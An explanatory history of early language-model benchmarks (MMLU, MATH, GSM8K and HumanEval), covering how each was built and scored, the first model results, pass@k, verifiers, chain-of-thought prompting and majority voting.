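Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% expert score without giving the test to a group of experts. For each exam behind MMLU, they looked for the score of a test taker at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they could not find one, they made what they called "an educated guess". The estimate therefore describes an imaginary panel with a top candidate in every subject. No single person would be expected to reach it, since few people are excellent lawyers, doctors and physicists at once.

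The crowd workers took the test and scored 34.5%, which comes to only 13% after correction for guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the result in one sentence, without giving the number of workers or their pay.

People who were paid to work carefully did much better. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues studied how non-experts can supervise a model that knows more than they do. They paid five people at least $20 an hour, and each answered 100 MMLU questions without help or web search. Four of them averaged 57.2%, and a vote weighted by their confidence reached 66.0%. The fifth scored 84% and was left out because the study needed people who lacked the relevant knowledge. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but thought this person was probably unusually good at trivia. With the fifth person included,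 the average is about 63%.

Five people and 100 questions make a small sample, but the gap from the crowd workers' 34.5% is too large for the choice of questions alone to explain. Differences in effort are a likely explanation. Errors in the test may be another, since Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting mistakes in their trial runs, and MMLU's maintainers corrected the most systematic ones before the main study. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was better than the crowd workers but well below the careful non-specialists.

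Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026). This is higher than the estimated expert score, but it doesn't establish that the models outperform experts, because the estimate is based partly on guesses and some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong.

### Doubts about scale, and a failed law model

Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to last, and were unsure whether larger models alone would solve it. Research at the time indicated that a model ten times larger needed about five times as much training text. Models with trillions of parameters would be extremely expensive, and text on specialised subjects might run out first, because people write much less about them than about everyday life.

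"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also describes an attempt to raise the score in one subject directly. RoBERTa-base, a small language model, scored 32.8% on Professional Law after fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions. Additional pretraining on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score to only 36.1%. The paper concludes that more good text on a subject can help but may not be enough.

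That conclusion was reasonable for RoBERTa-base, but that model has only 125 million parameters, and the largest GPT-3 has 1,400 times as many. Of the four versions of GPT-3, only the largest had clearly beaten chance on MMLU, so a small model's failure to benefit from legal text was weak evidence about what a large model could learn from it.

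## MATH and GSM8K in 2021: one test too hard, one made easier

GPT-3's worst subjects on MMLU were mostly those that needed calculation, and in that format it had no room to write down its working. In March 2021, Hendrycks and seven colleagues published MATH, which requires a model to produce the answer itself. The problems were so hard that no model reached 7%, and much larger models scored barely better than small ones. Seven months later, OpenAI published GSM8K, which had far easier problems so that scores would show progress.

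### Problems that need an idea

MATH, short for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics, has 12,500 problems, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Many later scores come from MATH-500, a sample of 500 of the test problems. The seven subjects are prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Within each subject, problems are rated from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest). The opening questions of the AMC 8, an American contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while questions from the AIME, an invitational exam for high scorers in other contests, are level 5.

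Models could already do some kinds of mathematics well. One had solved more than 95% of a set of computer-generated integrals. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* calls such exercises "plug-and-chug", because the method is obvious and only the calculation remains. Most MATH problems can't be solved by directly applying a standard school method.

One of them is to find the smallest possible value of $\frac{a^2+b^2}{a-b}$ for positive numbers $a$ and $b$ with $a > b$ and $ab = 8$. The hard part is seeing that $a^2+b^2$ should be rewritten in terms of $a-b$, as $(a-b)^2 + 2ab$, which is $(a-b)^2 + 16$. The remaining calculations are easy. With $d$ standing for $a-b$, the expression becomes $d + \frac{16}{d}$. For positive $d$ this is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $d = 4$, so the answer is 8.

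The model puts its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and a program compares that answer with the key. The program standardises the format first, so 0.5 matches 1/2 and units are optional. It ignores the reasoning. On the problem above, a version of GPT-2 wrote a string of invalid inequalities, but its final answer, 8, matched the key.

Some of the problems in MATH may not come from competitions, although it is usually described as a set of competition problems. Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches competition mathematics, complained to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of MATH, that over 10,000 of the 12,500 problems closely matched ones in its online practice system. Some of those came from contests, but the company said its staff had written others and all of the solutions. Hendrycks's team had credited the problems to the Mathematical Association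 of America and argued that reusing them was lawful. Hugging Face had taken the data set down by 16 January 2025, according to *MATH*, part of the documentation for Inspect Evals. Inspect Evals, a free library of AI tests, switched to another copy.

### The first scores on MATH

Hendrycks's team gave its GPT-2 models extra pretraining on over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about five million computer-generated problems, then fine-tuned them on MATH. It couldn't do the same with GPT-3, because OpenAI didn't allow outsiders to pretrain the model or to fine-tune its largest version.

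| Model | Preparation | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | extra pretraining and fine-tuning | 5.4% |
| GPT-2, 0.3 billion | extra pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.2% |
| GPT-2, 0.7 billion | extra pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.4% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | extra pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 Curie | eight examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 Curie | fine-tuning | 5.6% |
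| GPT-3 Davinci, 175 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

The largest GPT-3 scored lower than a GPT-2 model less than a hundredth of its size, which reflects the models' preparation more than the models themselves. The scores do contain some information, since the best GPT-2 model solved around 15% of level 1 problems and around 4% of level 5. But the smallest one did better in precalculus (7.3%) than in prealgebra (5.2%), the reverse of what we would expect from a student, so the differences between subjects are hard to take seriously.

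For a human comparison, six university students, four of them co-authors of the paper, tried 20 random test problems in an hour without a calculator. A computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics solved 8, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, or 90%, and missed two through arithmetic slips. The other four solved 13, 14, 15 and 18. With only 20 problems, the margin of error on the 40% is about ±21 points, and six computer science students don't represent people in general. The results do show that MATH is hard for educated adults, at least under a time limit.

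### A model with 10^35 parameters

Hendrycks's team estimated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40% on MATH if the trend continued. GPT-3 has fewer than $10^{12}$. The estimate assumes that every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points, and the smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce it. A fifteenfold increase in size raised the score by 1.5 points, which is 1.28 points per factor of ten. The remaining 33.1 points would then take about 26 more factors of ten:

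$$\log_{10} N \approx \log_{10}(1.5\times 10^{9}) + \frac{40 - 6.9}{1.28} \approx 9.2 + 25.9 = 35.1$$

This is a very long extrapolation from a very small gain. Sampling noise alone gives the 1.5-point gain a margin of about 0.9 points, and the two ends of that range give estimates of $10^{25}$ and $10^{79}$ parameters. The straight line is also a doubtful choice. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, scores rise slowly near the floor and faster in the middle, so extending a line from the flat part overestimates the parameters needed. Fitting that curve to the same two scores, assuming capability rises steadily with the logarithm of size, gives about $10^{19}$.

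Even $10^{19}$ parameters is tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3, so whichever curve is used, making the models of 2021 bigger and changing nothing else was not going to solve MATH. Hendrycks's team concluded that the field would need new algorithms, a prediction that held up much better than their parameter estimate.

### GSM8K: grade-school problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) argued in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that MATH was poorly suited to comparing methods because every model scored between 3% and 7%. They designed GSM8K to hit what they called a "difficulty sweet spot", with problems that the largest models often failed but that involved no difficult mathematics.

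GSM8K (for "Grade School Math") has about 8,500 problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. Freelancers wrote the first thousand, and the data company Surge AI supplied most of the rest. In instructions that Surge AI has published, OpenAI asked the writers for problems with whole-number answers and solutions of two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with nothing too hard to do in one's head. It also told them not to reuse a setting. Software compared the problems so that near-duplicates could be discarded. One discarded pair had the same structure, with bottles of soda and water in one problem and pens and pencils in the other.

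Other workers then solved every problem again, and OpenAI repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. In a second check on a smaller set, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues took to be the share with serious errors or ambiguities. If that is right, the highest score a model could be expected to reach is around 98%.

One problem concerns a kennel with three German Shepherds and two bulldogs. Each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week?

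1. The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day.
2. The bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms a day.
3. Together they eat 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day.
4. In a week they eat 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms.

A fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters answered 56. It correctly multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7 and added the results, but it did not account for there being more than one dog of each breed.

Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every GSM8K problem. When OpenAI gave some of the problems to a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds, the children scored 60%.

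### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the answer, it solves a problem of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. A model that is 90% accurate per step solves an eight-step problem 43% of the time, and raising that accuracy to 99% raises its success rate to 92%.

Few GSM8K problems are that long. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul counted the steps in the official solutions to the test set. Just over half of the problems take two or three steps, and only 23 of the 1,319 take eight or more. Applying the formula to their counts gives the last column of this table.

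| Accuracy per step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps | Whole GSM8K test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 69% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

A model that usually gets a single step right can therefore do badly on the whole test. The formula also shows how much a small gain in per-step accuracy helps once a model is already reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate the length of task a model can finish with success rate $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln p$. For a 50% success rate, that is between six and seven steps at 90% per-step accuracy and about 69 steps at 99%.

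Real models only roughly follow the formula. *RetroThinker* (2026) reports GSM8K results by number of steps for two versions of a model that reasons about spoken questions. The weaker version solved 23.1% of three-step problems. The formula then gives 61% accuracy per step and predicts a score of 14% on four-step problems, where this version scored 12.8%. The stronger version scored 25.2% on four-step problems, against a prediction of 27%. Both versions scored close to zero on problems with six or more steps, although the formula predicts about 14% for the stronger version at six steps. Perhaps the steps in long problems are harder, or accuracy falls as the solution gets longer.

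The assumption that one mistake is fatal seems fair for the models of 2021. Those models wrote one token after another and had no mechanism for going back. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, even when the models were very large. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering, did not have this problem.

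A "step" on GSM8K also involves two skills, deciding what to calculate and calculating it. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to use a calculator, which prevented many arithmetic errors. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Qiu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured the two skills separately in later models. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did 85.5% of individual calculations correctly. If calculation had been its only weakness, it would have scored about 58% on GSM8K, but it scored 26.8%. With a plan written by GPT-4 that contained no calculations, it scored 52.4%. The plan removed about a third of its failures, presumably those where it didn't know what to work out next, as with the dogs. Calculation errors could account for most of the rest.

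### Generating a hundred answers and choosing one

Cobbe and colleagues first tried plain fine-tuning on the 7,500 or so training problems, with GPT-3 models of several sizes. Bigger models did better, but slowly. If the score kept rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the test, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. More data looked like an expensive way out too, since the 175-billion model seemed to need at least a hundred times as many training problems. (By 2024, Qiu and colleagues could report 86.1% for a model with 72 billion parameters.)

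Their alternative was to train a second model, called a verifier, to judge solutions:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the training problems and their written solutions. This is the generator. Two passes through the data are enough, because with more training its solutions become too similar to one another.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, with some randomness so that they differ. This produces about 750,000 solutions.
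3. Label each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Some solutions with bad reasoning reach the right number by luck and get the wrong label.
4. Train the verifier on the labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
5. For each test problem, have the generator write 100 new solutions, score them all with the verifier, and return the one with the highest score.

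The method works partly because a generator that solves a problem only 3% of the time has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. The verifier still has to pick out the right solution, but checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so adding the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its verifier system scored 55% on the problems the children took, and described this as nearly twice the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-3.

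The smaller system needed more computation to answer each question, though. Writing 100 solutions with 6 billion parameters takes over three times as much computation as writing one solution of the same length with 175 billion, and the verifier then has to read all 100. Cobbe and colleagues had found a way to raise accuracy by using more test-time compute, meaning computation done while answering a question rather than during training.

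The verifier didn't help when the training set was small, apparently because it memorised the right answers instead of learning to recognise good reasoning. For the 6-billion-parameter model, sampling more solutions helped up to about 400 per problem, and after that the score fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to the greater chance that a larger pool contains a wrong solution the verifier rates highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the argument thoroughly.

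### Whether to write out the steps

All of this depended on the generator writing full solutions. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its GSM8K score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Hendrycks's team had found the opposite on MATH, where their best GPT-2 model scored 6.9% when it answered immediately and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. This difference is small, but with 5,000 questions it is larger than sampling noise would normally produce.

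A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps gives it more computation and lets it read back earlier results. But each step is also a chance to make a mistake that the rest of the solution builds on. Hendrycks's team blamed this "snowballing effect" for the lower score and expected written solutions to become useful once models made fewer mistakes.

That fits both results. Each step in a GSM8K solution is a single calculation, much like those in the training solutions, so even a 6-billion-parameter model wrote useful steps. On MATH, the GPT-2 models could hardly use a correct solution, let alone write one. Given all of the official solution except the final answer, a 0.7-billion-parameter version produced that answer only about 40% of the time.

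The two models differed in size and training as well as in the test they took, and only one had a calculator, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the test. Later work supports parts of the explanation. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) found that writing down intermediate results greatly improved models at long addition and at tracing what a computer program does, where each step is simple. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that examples with written steps in the prompt helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse. The 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K did benefit from written steps after fine-tuning on thousands of solutions, so size can't be the only thing that matters.

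### Two capability tiers

GSM8K separates models that can reliably follow a short story and do a few elementary sums in the right order from models that lose track. This distinction was useful in 2021, when scores ranged from 5.2% for the 6-billion-parameter model without written steps to about 55% for the verifier system.

MATH was built to test whether a model can choose a method for an unfamiliar problem. Even a model that made no calculation errors would not find the minimum of $\frac{a^2+b^2}{a-b}$ unless it found the right way to rewrite the expression. No model in 2021 was good enough for MATH to separate it clearly from the others.

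The two tiers overlap, because GSM8K also requires a model to decide what to calculate, and MATH has some very easy problems. One of the 20 that the students tried gives the square of 15 as 225 and requires finding the other number with the same square. Finding the answer, −15, takes one step, and hardly any GSM8K problems are that short.

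## HumanEval in 2021: code judged by running it

MATH and GSM8K can be scored against an answer key because each problem has one right answer. Very different programs can do the same job, so HumanEval, which OpenAI published in July 2021, comes with software that runs each program a model writes and checks the results. OpenAI built the benchmark to measure Codex, its family of GPT models fine-tuned on public code. Descendants of these models powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. HumanEval became the de facto standard for testing how well language models write code, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2024).

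### Similar text, different behaviour

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. These made-up functions, meant to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, show the problem:

```
# A (the reference)
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2

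# B
def total(n):
    return sum(range(n + 1))

# C
def total(n):
    return n * (n - 1) // 2
```

For n = 4, A and B return the correct answer, 10, but C returns 6. Yet C differs from the reference by only one character, while B looks quite different from it.

In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues measured how many correct programs an exact comparison would reject. When their model translated functions from C++ to Java, only 3.1% of the results matched the reference exactly, but 60.9% returned the right outputs when tested. They also wrote that BLEU did not correlate well with correctness, but their results are weak evidence for that, because BLEU and the tests ranked their six language pairs in the same order.

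*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence. APPS is a set of 10,000 programming problems, many from competitions. BLEU scores rose as the problems got harder, although the models solved fewer of them. On the two harder levels, a small GPT-2 also scored higher on BLEU than GPT-Neo, which solved nearly three times as many problems overall.

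*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced Codex and HumanEval, compared the BLEU scores of right and wrong programs written by Codex. On the four randomly chosen problems it plotted, the two sets of scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) still found positive correlations between BLEU and correctness on HumanEval, from 0.11 to 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code in 2020, had correlations about as low in the same comparison.

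### The 164 problems

Each HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a Python function, which states its name and inputs, and a description in English, usually with examples. The model writes the rest. The software then runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a model trained on public code might write something harmful. The function counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, which the model hasn't seen. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, few enough that some wrong programs pass. A later version, HumanEval+, added about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

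One of the easiest problems is to add 1 to each number in a list. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved it in 90% of attempts. A much harder problem supplies a function that splits a string into groups of three characters and moves the first character of each group to the end, so that "abcdef" becomes "bcaefd". The model has to write a function that reverses this, and Codex succeeded in 0.5% of attempts.

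Many wrong programs were nearly right. Chen and colleagues printed eight of Codex's attempts at a function that checks whether a number is prime. Three were correct, four treated 1 as prime even though the description gave that case as an example, and one was an unfinished placeholder.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because they had trained Codex on code from 54 million projects, a large share of the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. If they had copied problems from a competition website, the training data might have included the solutions. More than ten public projects contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, one of the sources of APPS. Writing new problems reduces this risk but can't remove it. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which presented a similar Google test called MBPP, noted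 that a task as simple as reversing a string must appear in the training data in some form.

Most of the problems are easy for a programmer. In *PythonSaga* (2024), Yadav, Beniwal and Singh had five computer science postgraduates rate them, and by majority vote 84.8% were easy and only one problem was hard. These ratings may not predict which problems are hard for a model, since *TaskEval* (2024) reports that human and model difficulty often disagreed. Chen and colleagues didn't measure a human score, but they expected a strong student who had finished an introductory programming course to solve more of the problems than Codex.

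### Counting success over several attempts

Programmers rarely get everything right the first time, and a model can easily write many versions of a function. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of a problem's tests. They took the measure from *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which used it to evaluate programs generated from step-by-step descriptions.

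The simplest way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any of them works. This gives a noisy result, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of programs, n, usually 200, and counted the correct ones, c. They then calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and averaged the result over all problems. The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose k programs from the n, and the top is the number of ways to choose k that all fail.

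Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them work. There are 10 ways to choose three of the five, and only one includes no working program. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

A more obvious formula is $1-(1-p)^k$, where p is the share of programs that worked. With p at 0.4, it gives $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$. This would be right if the model's true success rate were 0.4, but five programs give only a rough estimate of that rate, and the errors don't cancel out. The table shows what happens when the true rate is 0.4 and the correct answer is therefore 0.784.

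| Correct programs out of five | How often this happens | Estimate by Chen and colleagues' formula | Estimate by the obvious formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 0.6 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.9 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 1 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.784 | 0.700 |

The obvious formula is too low on average, by about eight points here. The other formula can be well off on a single problem, but it is correct on average. This matters because a HumanEval score is an average over 164 problems, which reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. The obvious formula's bias also shrinks as n grows, so a model could seem better just because its developer had generated more programs.

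### The first scores on HumanEval

| Model | Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 billion | 0% | – |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex, small version | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

(Two of these figures come from the paper's abstract and differ slightly from its detailed results, which give 11.6% for GPT-J and 72.3% for Codex with 100 attempts.)

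The GPT-3 model in this comparison was the same size as the largest Codex, so the difference between them comes from training on code. GPT-J, a public model whose training data included 8% GitHub code, did slightly worse than a Codex model one-twentieth its size. Chen and colleagues even found that starting from GPT-3 gave Codex no better results than training on code from scratch, though it made training faster.

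Chen and colleagues trained Codex-S further on correct, self-contained functions, the kind of program HumanEval requires. They collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview practice sites, and about 40,000 from functions in real projects. They discarded problems that Codex failed to solve in 100 attempts, since those were likely to be unclear or too hard. Because HumanEval has only 164 problems, the nine-point gain on one attempt could partly be noise, but the average gain across all model sizes was 6.5 points. A HumanEval score therefore depends partly on how closely a model's training resembled the test.

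### Why 100 attempts helped so much

If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved 97% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 46.8%, so its success rate must have varied widely between problems. Extra attempts hardly matter on a problem that it solves 90% of the time, but on the unscrambling problem, where each attempt has a 0.5% chance, 100 attempts would include a correct program about 39% of the time.

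More varied attempts also helped. Developers can adjust how randomly a model picks each token, and Chen and colleagues used more randomness for 100 attempts than for one. More randomness makes a typical program worse but increases the chance that at least one works.

The gap shows that Codex could write a correct function for most of the problems, but not reliably. Austin and colleagues saw the same pattern on MBPP. Their largest model solved about 60% of the problems at least once in 80 attempts, but for many of these, only one or two of the attempts were correct.

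A user benefits from 100 attempts only if they can find one that works. Codex-S scored 77.5% with the tests available to pick it out, which is equivalent to having a perfect version of the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues used for GSM8K. Without the tests, Chen and colleagues chose the program to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, and it scored 44.5%. In *CodeT* (2022), a model writes its own tests and uses them to choose a program.

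Even a few tests can close much of the gap between one attempt and many. APPS problems come with three worked examples in the description. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one attempt, and produced at least one correct program for 25.0% of them with 1,000 attempts. When Chen and colleagues discarded every program that failed any of the three examples and picked one of the rest at random, it was correct for 22.8% of the problems.

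### Short functions and the rest of programming

HumanEval tests whether a model can write a short, correct, self-contained function from a clear description. This was a useful way to separate models in 2021, when one-attempt scores ranged from 0% to 37.7%. APPS problems were mostly harder, much as MATH problems were harder than those in GSM8K. GPT-3 solved 3 of the 5,000 APPS test problems, and Codex solved 0.02% of the competition-level ones with one attempt. APPS was harder partly because most of its problems require a complete program that reads input and prints output.

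Codex also had trouble with longer descriptions. Chen and colleagues built tasks by chaining simple instructions, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added instruction cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. That corresponds to an accuracy of 33% to 50% per step in the formula for multi-step problems on GSM8K. A human programmer who can carry out two such instructions should be able to carry out ten.

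HumanEval covers only a small part of programming. Its reference solutions average 7.8 lines (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, *CoderEval*, 2023) and use only Python and its standard library. Yu and colleagues examined 200 popular Python and Java projects and found that over 70% of the functions depended on other code, such as another part of the same project. *DevEval* (2024) gives a similar share for 500 projects, which averaged 239 files and about 43,000 lines. Finding where to make a change in that much code is a separate skill, which later benchmarks test with whole projects.

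HumanEval also doesn't test debugging, because the model starts with an empty function and never sees the result of a failed test. Bugs in existing code can make a model's own code worse. When Chen and colleagues put three solutions with subtle bugs before a HumanEval problem, Codex made more mistakes than it did after three correct solutions, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. The difference was larger for larger models.

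HumanEval also doesn't test whether a model can work out what a user wants from a vague request, which Austin and colleagues found matters a great deal. When they corrected unclear descriptions, unusual function formats and faulty tests in 100 MBPP problems, the share that their largest model solved at least once in 80 attempts rose from 63% to 79%.

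## 2022: models that write out their steps beat the forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the MMLU and MATH papers, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the 73 forecasters predicted 57.1% on average, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The best model scored 67.5%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results were far above the range the forecasters thought likely.

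The MATH forecast was wrong because of a single paper, which Google published on the day the forecasts were for. Until then the best published score was 6.9%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

One participant later recalled that the contest's website limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made the forecasters look more certain than they were. The limit can't explain why their central estimates were so low. Forecasters in a separate tournament in mid-2022 also did badly. People with strong records in general forecasting initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024.

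Neither result required a model vastly larger than GPT-3. The model that achieved the MATH score had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and the one that achieved the MMLU score had fewer than half as many.

### Eight worked examples

An ordinary few-shot prompt gives each example question with only its answer. Wei and colleagues at Google added the steps leading to it. In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while theirs includes the steps: two cans of three make six balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. A model that continues the text then tends to write out its steps too. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given the ordinary example, but with the worked example it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9.

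The steps that a model writes before its final answer are its chain of thought, so the method became known as chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and measured their effect on GSM8K scores. (They presumed the sizes of the GPT-3 versions.)

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
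| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest version of PaLM, a Google language model, more than tripled its score without any change to its weights. It finished two points above the verifier system that Cobbe and colleagues had built, which scored 55%, though a lead that small could be noise on a test of 1,319 questions. PaLM needed only eight examples and one solution per question, while the verifier system had needed about 7,500 training problems, a second model and 100 solutions per question.

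Written steps seem to help because the model takes the problem apart in words before answering. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, which scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with worked ones. To check whether the steps help only by giving the model more computation before the answer, they replaced the working with a row of dots, and LaMDA scored 6.4%. It scored 6.1% when the working came after the answer, which suggests that the steps do more than help the model recall relevant facts. With only an equation in place of the working, it scored 5.4%. The dots result is weaker evidence, though, because there was little reason to expect a model to make use of dots without training.

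The style of the example solutions also affected LaMDA's score. Three people each wrote solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% when prompted with each set. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version.

The small models that gained nothing failed even at tasks where the examples showed every step, such as joining the last letters of two words. The smallest PaLM did this correctly less than 20% of the time, and the largest about 99%. Small models were also weak at arithmetic, and they often repeated themselves without reaching an answer.

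Wei and colleagues also read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. Twenty came from misinterpreting the question, and 18 left out a step. One question was how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter version converted the feet to inches and answered 8.

Wei and colleagues put the threshold for benefiting from written-out steps at around 100 billion parameters, but the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score with them. Training matters as well as size. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the same eight examples to two versions of GPT-3 that they describe as both having 175 billion parameters. The older version scored 14.6% on GSM8K and the newer one 60.1%.

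### Letting the answers vote

The main contribution of Wang and colleagues was majority voting, which they called self-consistency. It makes use of the fact that a model can write many different solutions to one problem:

1. Give the model the worked examples and the new question.
2. Have it write many solutions (40 in their main experiments), with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Take the final answer from each solution and ignore the working.
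4. Return the most frequent answer.

If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the final answers of the $m$ solutions, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if solution $i$ ends in the answer $a$, and 0 otherwise.

Take the GSM8K problem about how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds (5 kilograms a day each) and two bulldogs (3 kilograms each). Five made-up solutions might go like this:

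| Working | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 21 a day, times 7 | 147 |
| 5 × 7 + 3 × 7, counting one dog of each breed | 56 |
| 3 × 35 + 2 × 21, working out each dog's week first | 147 |
| 3 × 5 × 7, forgetting the bulldogs | 105 |
| 3 × 5 + 2 × 3, forgetting the week | 21 |

The correct answer wins with two votes, although three of the five solutions are wrong, because mistakes usually lead to different numbers while all correct methods lead to 147. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time. If seven wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, then in 40 solutions the right answer will get about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4. But voting fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer. If most solutions counted one dog of each breed, 56 would win, and sampling more solutions would make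 that more certain.

Taking the most common answer from 40 solutions per question raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length. The score was almost the same, 74.1%, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions about equal probabilities.

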